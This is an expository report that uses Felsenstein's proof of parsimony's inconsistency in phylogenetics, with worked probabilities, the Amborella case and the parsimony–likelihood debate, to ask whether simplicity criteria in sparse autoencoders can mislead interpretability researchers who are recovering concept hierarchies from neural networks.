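# Can parsimony criteria mislead when recovering concept hierarchies inside models?

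## Trees, simplicity criteria and features inside models

Neural networks such as language models and image classifiers turn each input into a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out which concepts those numbers stand for and how the network arranges them. One arrangement they look for is a concept hierarchy, in which each child is a special case of its parent, as "labrador" is of "dog". Researchers have to infer the hierarchy from the network's activity, and more than one may fit. Widely used methods favor the one that gives the simplest account of the data.

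Biologists have used a similar rule, called parsimony, since the 1960s to reconstruct evolutionary trees. They choose the tree that needs the fewest character changes to explain the data. The debate over parsimony intensified when Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, proved that it can converge on the wrong tree as data accumulate. No published study seems to extend this result to concept hierarchies inside models, so the step from species to concepts is a new argument made in this report.

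Suppose a method reports that a language model groups "bat" with "swift" (the bird) rather than with "shrew". The model may really arrange animals by how they move, or its activity may support both groupings and the method returned the one that was simpler by its own measure. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) raises the same doubt about the most common tool for finding concepts in networks, whose strange outputs could come from the network or from the tool itself.

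Zoological classification cannot establish how a model organizes animals, although some networks do follow it closely. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a tree built from an image network's representations separated mammals from other animals at its root and reproduced much of the biological classification below that. But the same data can yield different arrangements under different methods. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016) compares two methods on 33 animals and 102 attributes. One produced a tree that resembles evolutionary branching. The other, which favors graphs with few links, placed the aquatic mammals near other mammals and also near the fish and the penguin.

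### How parsimony counts changes

The tips of a tree are its end points, which are species in biology and concepts when someone applies the method to a model. A character is an attribute scored for every tip, here as 1 or 0. Four tips are the smallest useful case for a tree without a root, because they can pair up in three ways. For example, with a bat, a swift, a shrew and a lizard, one tree might pair the bat with the swift, while a rival tree pairs the bat with the shrew.

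For the character "flies", the bat and the swift have state 1 and the other two have state 0. If the bat and the swift form a pair, one change on the branch between the two pairs explains all four states. If the bat pairs with the shrew, each pair contains a flier and a non-flier, and the tree needs two changes, for instance one on the bat's branch and one on the swift's. Flight did arise separately in bats and birds. Biologists use the term homoplasy for a shared state that the tips did not inherit from a common ancestor.

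| Character | Bat | Swift | Shrew | Lizard | Changes if bat pairs with swift | Changes if bat pairs with shrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Has wings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Catches insects in flight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Has fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Produces milk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Has feathers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | 8 | 9 |

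Parsimony wrongly favours the bat–swift tree, by a single change. The top three rows describe one adaptation, but the count treats them as three separate pieces of evidence. Without "has wings" and "catches insects in flight", the bat–swift tree needs 6 changes and the bat–shrew tree needs 5, so parsimony favours the shrew. Velasco (2013), in *Philosophy and Phylogenetics*, lists this treatment of traits as independent among the assumptions that are built into parsimony and cannot easily be relaxed.

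The feathers row adds one change to either tree, so it doesn't affect the choice. In Velasco's example of 20 characters and three species, 15 characters are like this. They add 15 to every tree's score, and the other five decide the result. Felsenstein showed that for four tips, the winning tree depends only on which of the three possible pairings the most characters support.

### Three ways to get the wrong tree

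An estimation method is consistent, in Felsenstein's definition, if its estimate is certain to converge to the true value as more and more data accumulate. For example, suppose each informative character independently supports the true tree with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong tree with probability 0.4. Parsimony picks the tree that more characters support. With five characters it picks the wrong tree about 32% of the time, and with 101 characters about 2% of the time. The errors at five characters come from having too little data, so collecting more makes them rarer.

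When the two probabilities are swapped, so that misleading resemblances outnumber inherited ones, the error rate is 68% with five characters and 98% with 101. Under these conditions the method is inconsistent, and more data make it more likely to give the wrong answer. Because the answer stabilizes in much the same way in both cases as the sample grows, a stable result is weak evidence of a correct one.

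In a worse case, the data cannot distinguish the answers at all. Matsen and Steel (2007), in *Phylogenetic mixtures on a single tree can mimic another topology*, considered two genes that share one tree but differ in how much change happened on each branch. They proved that, for two-state characters, the pooled data can have exactly the pattern frequencies that a single, unmixed tree of a different shape would produce. No method that uses only those frequencies can tell the two histories apart. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the simpler model will choose the unmixed tree, which is wrong if the data came from the mixture. This exact mimicry cannot happen under some standard four-state models of DNA.

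Statisticians call this last failure non-identifiability. Sober explains in *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood* that it can also arise from assumptions that are too loose. If every possible change on every branch has its own free probability, every tree fits the data perfectly. Fixing this requires a different kind of evidence or a stronger assumption, since more of the same data won't help.

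Several explanations can also fit the same neural network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many sub-networks reproduced its behaviour without error. Two algorithms also passed a test in which the researchers altered the network's internal states and checked that the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted. This was a toy network and the explanations were circuits, not hierarchies, but the example shows that full access to a model does not guarantee a single answer.

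### Features and the sparse autoencoder

Recovering a hierarchy of a model's concepts requires first identifying the concepts. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in the space of the model's internal activity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. Its representation would be a sum of directions for tennis, each player, England, a decisive victory and so on, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and reading single neurons does not recover them.

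A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo this overlap. Its encoder turns the model's activity into a much longer list of units, called latents, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. Its decoder rebuilds the original activity from the nonzero ones. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses as an illustration a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 that expands 768 numbers into 25,000 latents and has an L0, the average number of active latents, of 65.

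Dorrell writes the training objective as

$$\min_{W,\,z,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}_i\left[\ \lVert W z^{[i]} + b - x^{[i]} \rVert_2^2 \ +\ 2\lambda \lVert z^{[i]} \rVert_1\ \right], \qquad z^{[i]} \ge 0,\quad \lVert w_d \rVert_2 = 1.$$

Here $x^{[i]}$ is the model's activity on input $i$, and $z^{[i]}$ is the list of latent activations for that input. $W$ is the decoder, or dictionary, whose column $w_d$ is the direction for latent $d$, and $b$ is a constant offset. $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over inputs. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the reconstructed activity and the real activity. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (the 2 is there for algebraic convenience). Each column of $W$ must have length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations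 and lengthening the directions to compensate.

In a standard SAE, the encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, a weighted sum plus an offset, with negative values set to zero. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

An SAE, then, is an estimator, and one can ask of it what Felsenstein asked of parsimony. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, do so. They prove that for some dictionaries any accurate encoder has a rival that rebuilds the activity equally well and yet switches on different latents for a share of the inputs. In practice, two training runs on the same data can give different latents. They treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement: if runs disagree, they cannot all have found the model's true features. (Agreement proves less,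 for the reason that the calculation with 101 characters gave.)

Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that if a sparse set of true features exists, and the inputs show those features in every combination, then any smaller dictionary that describes the activity exactly must use at least twice as many features on at least one input. However, a strict hierarchy breaks the condition about combinations, because no input contains a labrador without a dog. They prove a separate recovery theorem for hierarchies.

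### When one feature is the parent of another

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if the child never fires without the parent. "Dog" is a parent of "labrador" because every input that activates "labrador" also activates "dog", but not the reverse. This rule applies to the model's features, and an SAE's latents may violate it even when the features obey it. This happens in feature absorption, when the parent's latent does not fire even though the child feature is present.

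*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same implication but arranges the concepts in a directed graph without loops instead of a tree, so a concept can have several parents. The bat, for example, could sit under both "mammal" and "flying animal". A method that can only produce a tree must drop one of these links, and which one it drops depends partly on the method. The graph also allows looser relations than "is a kind of", such as placing "tennis racket" under "tennis".

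The rule is easy to check but also easy to satisfy by accident. Dorrell took an SAE trained on ordinary web text and ran it on computer code. A latent for stray spaces and indentation fired on every input that activated another latent, so it met the definition of that latent's parent. On web text, the supposed child responds to islands and beaches. Whether one feature implies another therefore depends on the inputs, so a recovered hierarchy always describes a model's behavior on a particular body of data.

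The data can also be too uniform. If every dog in the sample is a labrador, "dog" and "labrador" fire on exactly the same inputs, and more text of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Peng and colleagues point out that nothing can separate two features that always occur together.

### What "simplest" measures

Parsimony in phylogenetics and sparsity in an SAE both favor economy, but they measure different things, so Felsenstein's result about parsimony does not automatically apply to sparsity. A parsimony score counts changes along the branches of a tree, so it can only be computed for a proposed tree. The sparsity penalty counts or weighs the active latents on each input and does not involve a tree. If every activation shrinks by a tenth, a penalty that weighs activations also falls by a tenth, but L0, which counts active latents, stays the same. Description length, another kind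 of simplicity criterion, is the number of bits needed to transmit the explanation.

These criteria can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two ways to encode "animal" and "bird". A flat code has one latent for birds and another for all other animals, and the two are never active together. A hierarchical code first sends whether the input contains an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. The comparison below assumes that animals appear in 25% of inputs and birds in 5%, the frequencies that Chanin and colleagues gave a parent and child in a toy experiment.

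| Code | Average active latents | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: "bird" or "other animal" | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Hierarchical: "animal", then "bird" if it applies | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The flat code uses fewer active latents, but the hierarchical code uses fewer bits. Although the difference in bits is small here, Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it always favours the hierarchical code for a parent and child of this kind. So a researcher who minimises active latents and one who minimises description length could disagree about whether the same model contains the concept "animal". A proof about fewest changes therefore does not carry over to fewest latents or shortest description without an argument connecting them, which would have to say, among other things, what in a model corresponds to a change along a branch.

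These criteria are easy to confuse because researchers use the same terms for different things. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "parsimony" for the number of entities that an explanation posits, but biologists mean something else by it. Peng and colleagues use "description length" for the largest number of features that any input needs, which is closer to what others call sparsity.

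### From activity to a tested hierarchy

Recovering a concept hierarchy takes four steps. First, the researcher defines the target by deciding whether it is a tree or a graph, which inputs it covers, and what would make an answer true of the model. Second, the researcher extracts features, usually with an SAE, whose sparsity penalty takes effect at this step. Third, the researcher draws the hierarchy. Some extractors build one in during training, while others produce a flat list of latents whose links must be inferred afterwards, and that inference may add its own simplicity criterion. Fourth, the researcher tests the hierarchy against evidence that wasn't used to draw it. In the bat example, the swift grouping must be able to fail this test if it came only from the method.

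## How parsimony can settle on the wrong tree

In the animal table, parsimony paired the bat with the swift because three of the rows described the same adaptation. Felsenstein showed that parsimony can fail even without such double counting. In his model, characters change independently and all follow the same probabilities, yet parsimony still converges on the wrong tree if some lineages change much more than others.

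### The four-tip case

Felsenstein's example has four tips, A, B, C and D. In the true tree, written (AB)(CD), a middle branch joins the pair A and B to the pair C and D. Each character has state 0 or 1, and a change from 0 to 1 is as likely as a change from 1 to 0. The probability that a character ends a branch in a different state from the one it started in is P on the branches to A and C, and Q on the branches to B and D and on the middle branch. Neither P nor Q can exceed one half, because even on a very long branch a character is at least as likely to end in its starting state as in the other.

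When P is larger than Q, A and C have long branches. A branch's length is the amount of change expected along it, so a branch can be long because it lasted a long time or because its lineage evolved quickly. In the animal example, A would be the bat, B the shrew, C the swift and D the lizard. The bat and the swift would have changed a great deal since they split from their closest relatives.

Four tips with two states allow 16 patterns, such as 1100, in which A and B have state 1 and C and D have state 0. In ten of them, all the tips agree or only one differs, so the pattern does not affect the choice of tree, as with the feathers row in the animal table. The other six form three pairs: 1100 and 0011 support (AB)(CD), 1010 and 0101 support (AC)(BD), and 1001 and 0110 support (AD)(BC). As more characters are added, each pattern's share approaches its probability, so parsimony converges on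 the tree whose two patterns have the highest combined probability.

To find these probabilities, start at the point where the branches to A and B meet, and suppose that the character has state 0 there. (Starting from state 1 gives the same result.) A character supports the true tree if A and B agree and C and D both have the opposite state. One possibility is that A and B both changed, which has probability PQ. C and D must then both be 0, so either nothing changed on the other three branches or all three changed. The alternative is that neither A nor B changed, which has probability (1 − P)(1 − Q). C and D must then both be 1, so either the middle branch changed and the branches to C and D did not, or the reverse. These last two options add up to Q(1 − Q). Writing $p_{AB}$ for the total probability of the patterns that pair A with B, and likewise for the other two trees, the same steps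 give

$$p_{AB} = PQ\,[(1-P)(1-Q)^2 + PQ^2] + (1-P)(1-Q)\cdot Q(1-Q)$$

$$p_{AC} = P(1-Q)\,[P(1-Q)^2 + (1-P)Q^2] + (1-P)Q\cdot Q(1-Q)$$

$$p_{AD} = P(1-Q)\cdot Q(1-Q) + (1-P)Q\,[P(1-Q)^2 + (1-P)Q^2]$$

Two subtractions then settle which tree wins:

$$p_{AC} - p_{AD} = (1-2Q)(P-Q)^2$$

$$p_{AC} - p_{AB} = (1-2Q)\,[P^2 - Q(1-Q)]$$

For Q below one half, the first difference is never negative, so (AD)(BC) is never the single best tree. The second is positive exactly when P² is greater than Q(1 − Q), and parsimony then converges on the wrong tree, (AC)(BD). *Tracing evolutionary links between species* (Steel, 2014) gives a short proof of the same condition, in which the second difference is the average number of extra changes per character that the true tree needs compared with the wrong one.

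When P and Q are small, P² is roughly the chance that both long branches change, and Q(1 − Q) is roughly the chance that the middle branch does. A change on the middle branch is the evidence that A and B belong together. If coincidental changes on the two long branches are more common than changes on the middle branch, more characters support pairing A with C than A with B, and parsimony gives the wrong tree. Biologists call this long-branch attraction.

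The algebra does not require the tips to be species, but applying it to concepts would need some counterpart to P and Q in a model.

### What more characters do

Take P = 0.4 and Q = 0.1. The three probabilities are

$$p_{AB} = 0.04 \times 0.49 + 0.54 \times 0.09 = 0.0682$$

$$p_{AC} = 0.36 \times 0.33 + 0.06 \times 0.09 = 0.1242$$

$$p_{AD} = 0.36 \times 0.09 + 0.06 \times 0.33 = 0.0522$$

| Patterns | Tree they support | Probability | Expected in 100 characters | Expected in 10,000 characters |
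|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100, 0011 | (AB)(CD), the true tree | 0.0682 | 7 | 682 |
| 1010, 0101 | (AC)(BD) | 0.1242 | 12 | 1,242 |
| 1001, 0110 | (AD)(BC) | 0.0522 | 5 | 522 |
| The other ten | None | 0.7554 | 76 | 7,554 |

About 94% of the characters that support the wrong tree changed on both the A and C branches and on no others. Even the support for the true tree is mostly coincidence, since fewer than half of the characters that support it changed on the middle branch alone.

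With 100 characters, the wrong tree leads the true one by 5.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The true tree comes out ahead in roughly 8% of samples, so a researcher with little data might get the right answer by luck. With 10,000 characters, the average lead is 560 and the standard deviation only about 44, so the true tree has practically no chance of coming out ahead.

If the two long branches are shortened to P = 0.2 and Q stays at 0.1, the probability that a character supports the true tree is 0.0778, compared with 0.0378 for (AC)(BD) and 0.0298 for (AD)(BC). The true tree has the most support, so parsimony is consistent. With Q at 0.1, parsimony becomes inconsistent when P exceeds 0.3.

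The 10,000 characters in the first example contain enough information to find the true tree, and Steel describes a simple method that would find it. The method takes *p*, the share of characters in which two tips differ, and corrects it for changes hidden by later changes, using the formula −½ log(1 − 2*p*). It then chooses the pairing with the smallest sum of within-pair distances. With P = 0.4 and Q = 0.1, the uncorrected shares add up to 0.84 for (AB)(CD) and 0.73 for (AC)(BD), which favors the wrong tree. The corrected sums, 1.83 and 2.06, favor the true tree. In the mixtures that Matsen and Steel studied, however, no method could have used the pattern frequencies to tell the trees apart.

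The correction works because it assumes the process that produced the data. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the tree and branch probabilities that make the observed data most probable, works for the same reason. Felsenstein recommended it as a consistent method, but he said its weakness is that it needs a model of character change that biologists can believe.

### Failure when change is rare

Felsenstein tested whether parsimony is reliable as long as characters seldom change. He used three tips and irreversible characters, which start at 0 and can change to 1 but never back. Camin–Sokal parsimony, an early version of the method, assumes characters of this kind. In the true tree, A and B share a branch after C splits off. The probability of change is Q on the shared branch and on the branch to B, and P on each of the branches to A and C.

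If we leave out a factor common to both probabilities, the pattern that wrongly groups A with C has probability P²(1 − Q)², because A and C must change separately while the other two branches stay at 0. The pattern that groups A with B has probability (1 − P)[Q + (1 − Q)PQ], because it can arise from one change on the shared branch or from separate changes in A and B. Parsimony fails when the first probability exceeds the second.

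For small Q, the boundary is close to P = √Q, and the same approximation holds for four tips. If Q is 0.01, parsimony fails once P exceeds about 0.1. If Q is 0.0001, it fails once P exceeds about 0.01, even though about 99% of characters pass unchanged along a long branch at that boundary. Parsimony therefore fails only when change is much more likely on the long branches than on the short ones, by a factor of about 10 in the first case and about 100 in the second. So if P and Q shrink in a fixed ratio, parsimony eventually becomes consistent, which is why Felsenstein could prove in 1973 that it works for sufficiently low rates of change.

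He did not claim that real data meet these conditions. He wrote that biologists will hardly ever have characters that are independent and all follow one probability model. He also allowed that readers might find the conditions for failure so extreme that the result vindicates parsimony, and parsimony's defenders have developed that reading.

### Why the bootstrap supports the wrong tree

Biologists usually attach a measure of support to each grouping in a tree, most commonly the bootstrap. The researcher draws 10,000 characters at random with replacement from a data set of 10,000, so some characters appear several times and others not at all. The researcher builds a tree from this new sample and repeats the procedure, often hundreds of times. If a grouping appears in 95% of the trees, its bootstrap support is 95%.

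In the example with P = 0.4, a typical data set of 10,000 characters has 1,242 that favor the wrong tree and 682 that favor the true one. Resampling typically changes that margin of 560 by only about 44, so the wrong tree wins practically every time and its support is 100%. Collecting more data would raise support for the wrong tree. With only 100 characters, split 12 to 7, it would beat the true tree in about 85% of resamples.

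The bootstrap estimates how much the answer would vary if the researcher sampled different characters of the same kind. It cannot measure how far that answer is from the truth, because every resample goes through the same method. Soltis and Soltis quote a 1989 defense of the bootstrap by Sanderson, who valued it as a test of "the robustness of a data set to perturbation". A data set can be robust in this sense and still be misleading. Model-based methods have a similar problem. Kuck et al. (2022) warn that both bootstrap values and Bayesian posterior probabilities, which express how probable a grouping is given the data and a model, can greatly overstate support when the model is wrong.

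A dispute over flowering plants shows how this can happen with real data. In 2003, Goremykin and colleagues compared 61 chloroplast genes from 13 land plants. Most of their analyses gave 100% support for a first split between monocots, the group that includes grasses and lilies, and all other flowering plants. Earlier studies, with fewer genes but usually many more species, had placed *Amborella*, a shrub from New Caledonia, on the first branch. Stefanović, Rice and Palmer (2004), in *Long branch attraction, taxon sampling, and the earliest angiosperms*, suspected long-branch attraction. The only monocots in the 2003 data were three grasses, which formed a long branch because their chloroplast genes evolve unusually fast. The other long branch led to the outgroup, the more distant relatives that biologists include to locate the root of the tree.

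Stefanović and colleagues replaced the grasses with *Acorus*, a monocot that evolves more slowly. Parsimony support for the monocot-first tree had been 100%, but after the swap, support for *Amborella* on the first branch was 100% with DNA and 93% with proteins. They also reanalyzed the original species with maximum likelihood. A model in which every DNA site changes at the same rate gave the monocot-first tree 61% support, while a model that allowed four different rates gave the *Amborella* tree 96%.

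Nobody can check these results against a known true tree. *Maximum Likelihood Inference of Small Trees in the Presence of Long Branches* points out that no method can show for certain that long-branch attraction produced a particular grouping. The case against the grasses-first tree is strong because changing the species sampled and changing the model each overturned it, and because other research groups also rejected it using different data. The exact position of *Amborella* is less certain. When Stefanović and colleagues added a water lily, most of their analyses grouped it with *Amborella* on the first branch.

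### More tips, even at equal rates

Felsenstein's four-tip example needs some lineages to change more than others. Lam (2021), in *Phylogeny of Five Taxa in the Felsenstein and Farris Zones*, reports that Hendy and Penny showed in 1989 that parsimony always converges on the true tree for four tips if all lineages evolve at the same constant rate. They also found that, even under this condition and however low the rate, there is a five-tip tree with internal branches so short that parsimony converges on the wrong tree.

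When all lineages evolve at the same rate, a branch is long because it covers a lot of time without a split in the tree. An old lineage with only one sampled species has such a branch. The researcher's choice of species can therefore cause parsimony to fail. Takezaki and Nei (1994) later studied the equal-rate problem for five, six and seven DNA sequences in *Inconsistency of the maximum parsimony method*.

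Lam also analyzed a five-tip case with unequal rates, in which one tip and the outgroup have long branches. At Q = 0.1, parsimony fails once P exceeds about 0.30, which is almost the same threshold as with four tips, so the fifth tip gives no protection there. The position of the long branches matters more than the extra tip. Lam finds that parsimony groups the two long branches correctly in the four-tip case if they belong to true sisters, a situation that defenders of parsimony have stressed.

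Short internal branches can also cause parsimony to fail for a different reason. *Inconsistency of parsimony under the multispecies coalescent* (2024) studies characters pooled from many genes, whose histories may differ from the species tree. For two of the three possible shapes of a rooted tree with five tips, parsimony converges on a wrong tree if the internal branches are short enough, because the gene histories conflict so often. For the third shape, the true tree is always the most parsimonious.

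### When adding tips helps

When long branches result from sparse sampling, adding species should be able to break them up. In the four-tip example, suppose that a new tip, A′, joins halfway along the branch to A, on a short branch with change probability 0.1. Characters in which A and A′ differ no longer favor either tree. When A and A′ agree, the chance that their shared state differs from the state at the base of A's original branch is 0.295, down from 0.4.

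When the two long branches have different probabilities, parsimony favors the wrong tree if the product of those probabilities exceeds Q(1 − Q), which is 0.09 here. Adding one tip to A's branch gives 0.295 × 0.4 = 0.118, which is still above 0.09. Adding a second tip, halfway along C's branch, lowers the product to 0.087, so parsimony narrowly favors the true tree over the one that joins the two long lineages.

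The effect of adding a tip depends on where it attaches. Stefanović and colleagues found that removing the fast tips worked, but adding *Acorus*, a slow relative, while keeping the grasses did not. Parsimony still gave 100% support to a tree that separated *Acorus* from the grasses and left the grasses on the first branch. *Acorus* had split from the other monocots early, and much of the rapid change came later, in the lineage leading to grasses, so adding it left most of the long branch intact.

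New tips do not need complete data. *Highly Incomplete Taxa Can Rescue Phylogenetic Analyses* compares four-species data sets with versions that add 12 species with many missing characters. The added species can improve accuracy, and the researchers tested whether they do so by subdividing long branches. However, extinction may have left no species to add. *Amborella* is the only known living member of its order, so biologists cannot break up its branch by sequencing its relatives' DNA.

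*A review of long branch attraction* identifies attraction to the outgroup as the most common form of the problem. It advises against trusting studies that use whole chloroplast genomes from only a few species, even when their support values are high. Thousands of extra characters reduce sampling error without shortening any branch.

### When parsimony fails and compatibility does not

Compatibility is another method from the 1960s. Two characters are compatible if some tree can explain both without homoplasy. The method finds the largest set of mutually compatible characters, builds a tree from them and ignores the rest. Felsenstein showed that it fails under the same conditions as parsimony in his three-tip example. With four tips, the patterns supporting each of the three possible trees also conflict with those supporting the other two, so the method again chooses the tree supported by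 the most characters.

With many tips, parsimony and compatibility can favor different trees. Scotland and Steel (2015), in *Circumstances in Which Parsimony but not Compatibility will be Provably Misleading*, consider data that mix two kinds of character. Some evolved without homoplasy and fit the true tree perfectly. The others are random, as if a coin toss had set the state of each tip. The researcher does not know which are which.

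One of Scotland and Steel's examples has 100 tips, 5,000 random characters and at most 30 perfect characters that carry information about the tree. Each perfect character separates a small group, of seven tips on average, from the rest. For a tree that fits all the perfect characters, they calculate that the expected number of other trees that need fewer changes across the whole data set and contain none of the groups marked out by those characters is at least 10<sup>100</sup>.

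The imbalance between the two kinds of character explains this. A perfect character that marks out seven tips needs one change on a tree that contains the group and at most seven on any other tree, so 30 such characters save at most 180 changes. The total number of changes that the 5,000 random characters need varies by a similar amount from tree to tree by chance. Since there are more than 10<sup>180</sup> trees on 100 tips, a vast number will fit the random characters well enough to offset the extra changes in the perfect ones.

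Compatibility avoids this problem because random characters almost never agree with one another when there are many tips. Two random characters are compatible about 91% of the time with four tips, but only about one time in a trillion with 100. If the perfect characters mark out at least 20 different groups, there is about a 99% chance that the largest compatible set consists of exactly those characters.

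Scotland and Steel do not recommend a general return to compatibility. Real characters rarely divide so neatly into perfect and random, and when most have a moderate amount of homoplasy, compatibility tends to do worse than methods that use all the data. Characters that converged together can also form a large compatible set that supports the wrong tree. Their theorem gives an expected number of better-scoring trees, so it does not strictly prove that the single most parsimonious tree is wrong, though they consider it very unlikely to be right. Maximum likelihood can have the same problem, because it chooses a most parsimonious tree if it assumes one rate for all characters and the data include enough characters that never vary.

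## When biologists trust parsimony, and why they disagree

Felsenstein's proof did not persuade everyone. In 2016 the editors of the journal *Cladistics* declared parsimony the journal's "epistemological paradigm" and wrote that the hypothetical problem of inconsistency was no philosophical reason to reject it. Brower, one of the editors, defended that position in a 2019 lecture (*Systematics and Parsimony*). Most biologists who build trees from DNA now use likelihood or related methods instead. Both sides accept the algebra, but they disagree about whether real characters behave like the ones in the proof and whether inferring a tree requires a model of evolution.

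### Fewer ad hoc hypotheses

In *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis* (1983), the best-known defense of parsimony, Farris argued that parsimony follows from the way scientists treat evidence. A biologist who pairs the bat with the shrew has to dismiss the wings that the bat shares with the swift as homoplasy. Without other support, that dismissal is an ad hoc hypothesis, which serves only to protect the tree. Anyone free to make such dismissals could keep any tree whatever the data, so biologists should choose the tree that needs the fewest. Farris added that a tree explains a shared feature only if the tips inherited it from a common ancestor, so the most parsimonious tree also explains the most.

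Critics objected that a method that minimizes homoplasy must assume homoplasy is rare. Farris answered with an example of three species, A, B and C, in which ten characters group A with B and one groups B with C. Grouping A with B is correct if just one of the ten characters came from an ancestor that only A and B share, even if the other nine are coincidences. Suppose homoplasy is so common that it affects all but one of the eleven characters. If each character is equally likely to be the exception, the odds are ten to one that the exception groups A with B. If homoplasy affects all eleven, the data don't settle the question, and the parsimonious tree is no worse than the alternatives. Farris concluded that abundant homoplasy weakens the case for the parsimonious tree but cannot by itself favor a different one.

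Felsenstein's equations support him on this narrow point. If P and Q are both 0.4, every branch is long and coincidences are common. Yet of 10,000 characters, about 1,312 support the true tree and 1,152 support each of the wrong ones, so parsimony converges on the true tree. With P at 0.4 and Q at 0.1, there is less change overall, but parsimony fails. The outcome depends on which groupings the coincidences support. Farris calculates his odds as if all eleven characters were equally exposed to homoplasy. When two lineages change much more than the others, coincidences favor one particular pairing, and all ten characters in a ten-to-one majority may be coincidences.

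Farris also compared parsimony to linear regression. The least-squares line minimizes the scatter of the points around it, yet few people think that using it assumes the scatter is small. This is a good reply to the objection that minimizing something presupposes there is little of it. But statisticians trust least squares because of a theory with its own assumptions, such as that the errors average zero everywhere along the line. If the errors depend on the predictor, the slope converges on a wrong value as data accumulate, much as parsimony can converge on a wrong tree.

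Farris argued against Felsenstein that consistency is a relation between a method and a model. If the model is false, inconsistency under it implies little about accuracy in practice. He thought the model was plainly false because systematists do not draw characters at random from an endless supply, and characters do not all change with the same probabilities. He suggested that tooth counts change more often in fishes than in mammals, while paired appendages change more often in mammals. Biologists can also look at a character again. A bat's wing is skin stretched between long fingers, and a swift's is feathers on a forelimb. Scoring them as two different states instead of one would tie the trees in the animal table at nine changes each.

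Closer inspection helps much less with DNA, because each site has only four possible states and an adenine that arose twice looks exactly like one that arose once. Parsimony can also fail when the probabilities differ between characters. Suppose that P is 0.4 for half of the characters and 0.2 for the other half, with Q at 0.1 throughout. Parsimony would recover the right tree from the second half alone, but across all 10,000 characters, about 810 would support the wrong tree and 730 the right one. If the fast-changing lineages differed from character to character, parsimony would do better, because the coincidences would scatter over all three pairings. Farris suggested something close to this when he wrote that each feature seems to evolve in only a restricted part of the tree. Parsimony alone cannot establish whether this is true of the data.

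### Can a single history have a probability?

Siddall and Kluge (1997) made a more radical objection in *Probabilism and Phylogenetic Inference*, rejecting the statistical approach altogether. They argued that frequency probability describes how often something happens in a class with many members, but evolution happened only once. Mammals are one particular branch of that history, and only one tree can be true, so there is no population of trees in which a tree could be frequent or rare. As an example, they described an antivenom that 86% of patients survive after taking. If a patient named Pablo takes it and lives, the figure does not explain why, because it would be equally compatible with his death. They called the problem of consistency a red herring because, they argued, nobody can ever know that an estimate has reached the truth.

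Haber replied that their argument conflates two kinds of possibility. Only one history took place, but several trees remain possible given what biologists know. He concluded that once this ambiguity is removed, the argument is invalid, rests on a false premise or doesn't address the view it criticizes. Likelihood also doesn't require a population of trees, since it only compares how probable the observed characters would be under each tree.

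Siddall and Kluge wanted to rest parsimony on Karl Popper's degree of corroboration instead. In plainer symbols than theirs, it is

$$C = \frac{L - E}{L - J + E}$$

Here *L*, the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and the background knowledge. Given the background knowledge alone, *E* is the probability of the evidence, and *J* is the probability of the evidence and the hypothesis together. If two trees are equally probable beforehand, the one with the higher likelihood always gets the higher corroboration. De Queiroz and Poe therefore argued in 2001 that Popper's measure favors likelihood methods. Siddall and Kluge insist that Popper's probabilities are logical and not frequencies, but they would still need to show that the tree with the fewest changes makes the evidence most probable. Whether it does depends on how characters change.

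Brower objected in a 2018 review of the consistency argument that every real data set is finite. This objection is harder to dismiss, but in Felsenstein's example parsimony rarely picks the true tree even with a finite sample of 100 characters.

### What likelihood requires

Felsenstein's alternative, likelihood, is consistent when its model is right and no other tree predicts the same pattern frequencies. A four-tip tree has five branches. If each branch has a single probability of change that applies to all characters, there are five numbers to estimate, and every new character adds information about them.

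In 1973, Farris used a likelihood argument to show that, under a broad model, the most parsimonious tree is also the most likely one if the researcher estimates the ancestors' states along with the tree. Felsenstein's version instead adds up the probabilities of all possible ancestral states. The difference matters because a four-tip tree has two unobserved ancestors, so Farris's method must estimate two states for every character, or 20,000 states for 10,000 characters. More characters do not make the earlier states any more certain, because each adds two new unknowns.

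Neyman and Scott described this problem in 1948. Suppose a laboratory measures many objects of unknown size twice each with the same instrument and wants to know the instrument's error variance. If it estimates all the sizes and the variance together by maximum likelihood, the estimated variance converges on half the true value as the number of objects grows. The usual proof that maximum likelihood is consistent assumes that the number of unknowns stays fixed. Farris's argument violates that assumption, so it cannot be used to defend parsimony against Felsenstein's result. By 1983 Farris had stopped relying on it. He described his own models as "uncorroborated (and no doubt false)" and wrote that they could not support parsimony any more than Felsenstein's could undermine it.

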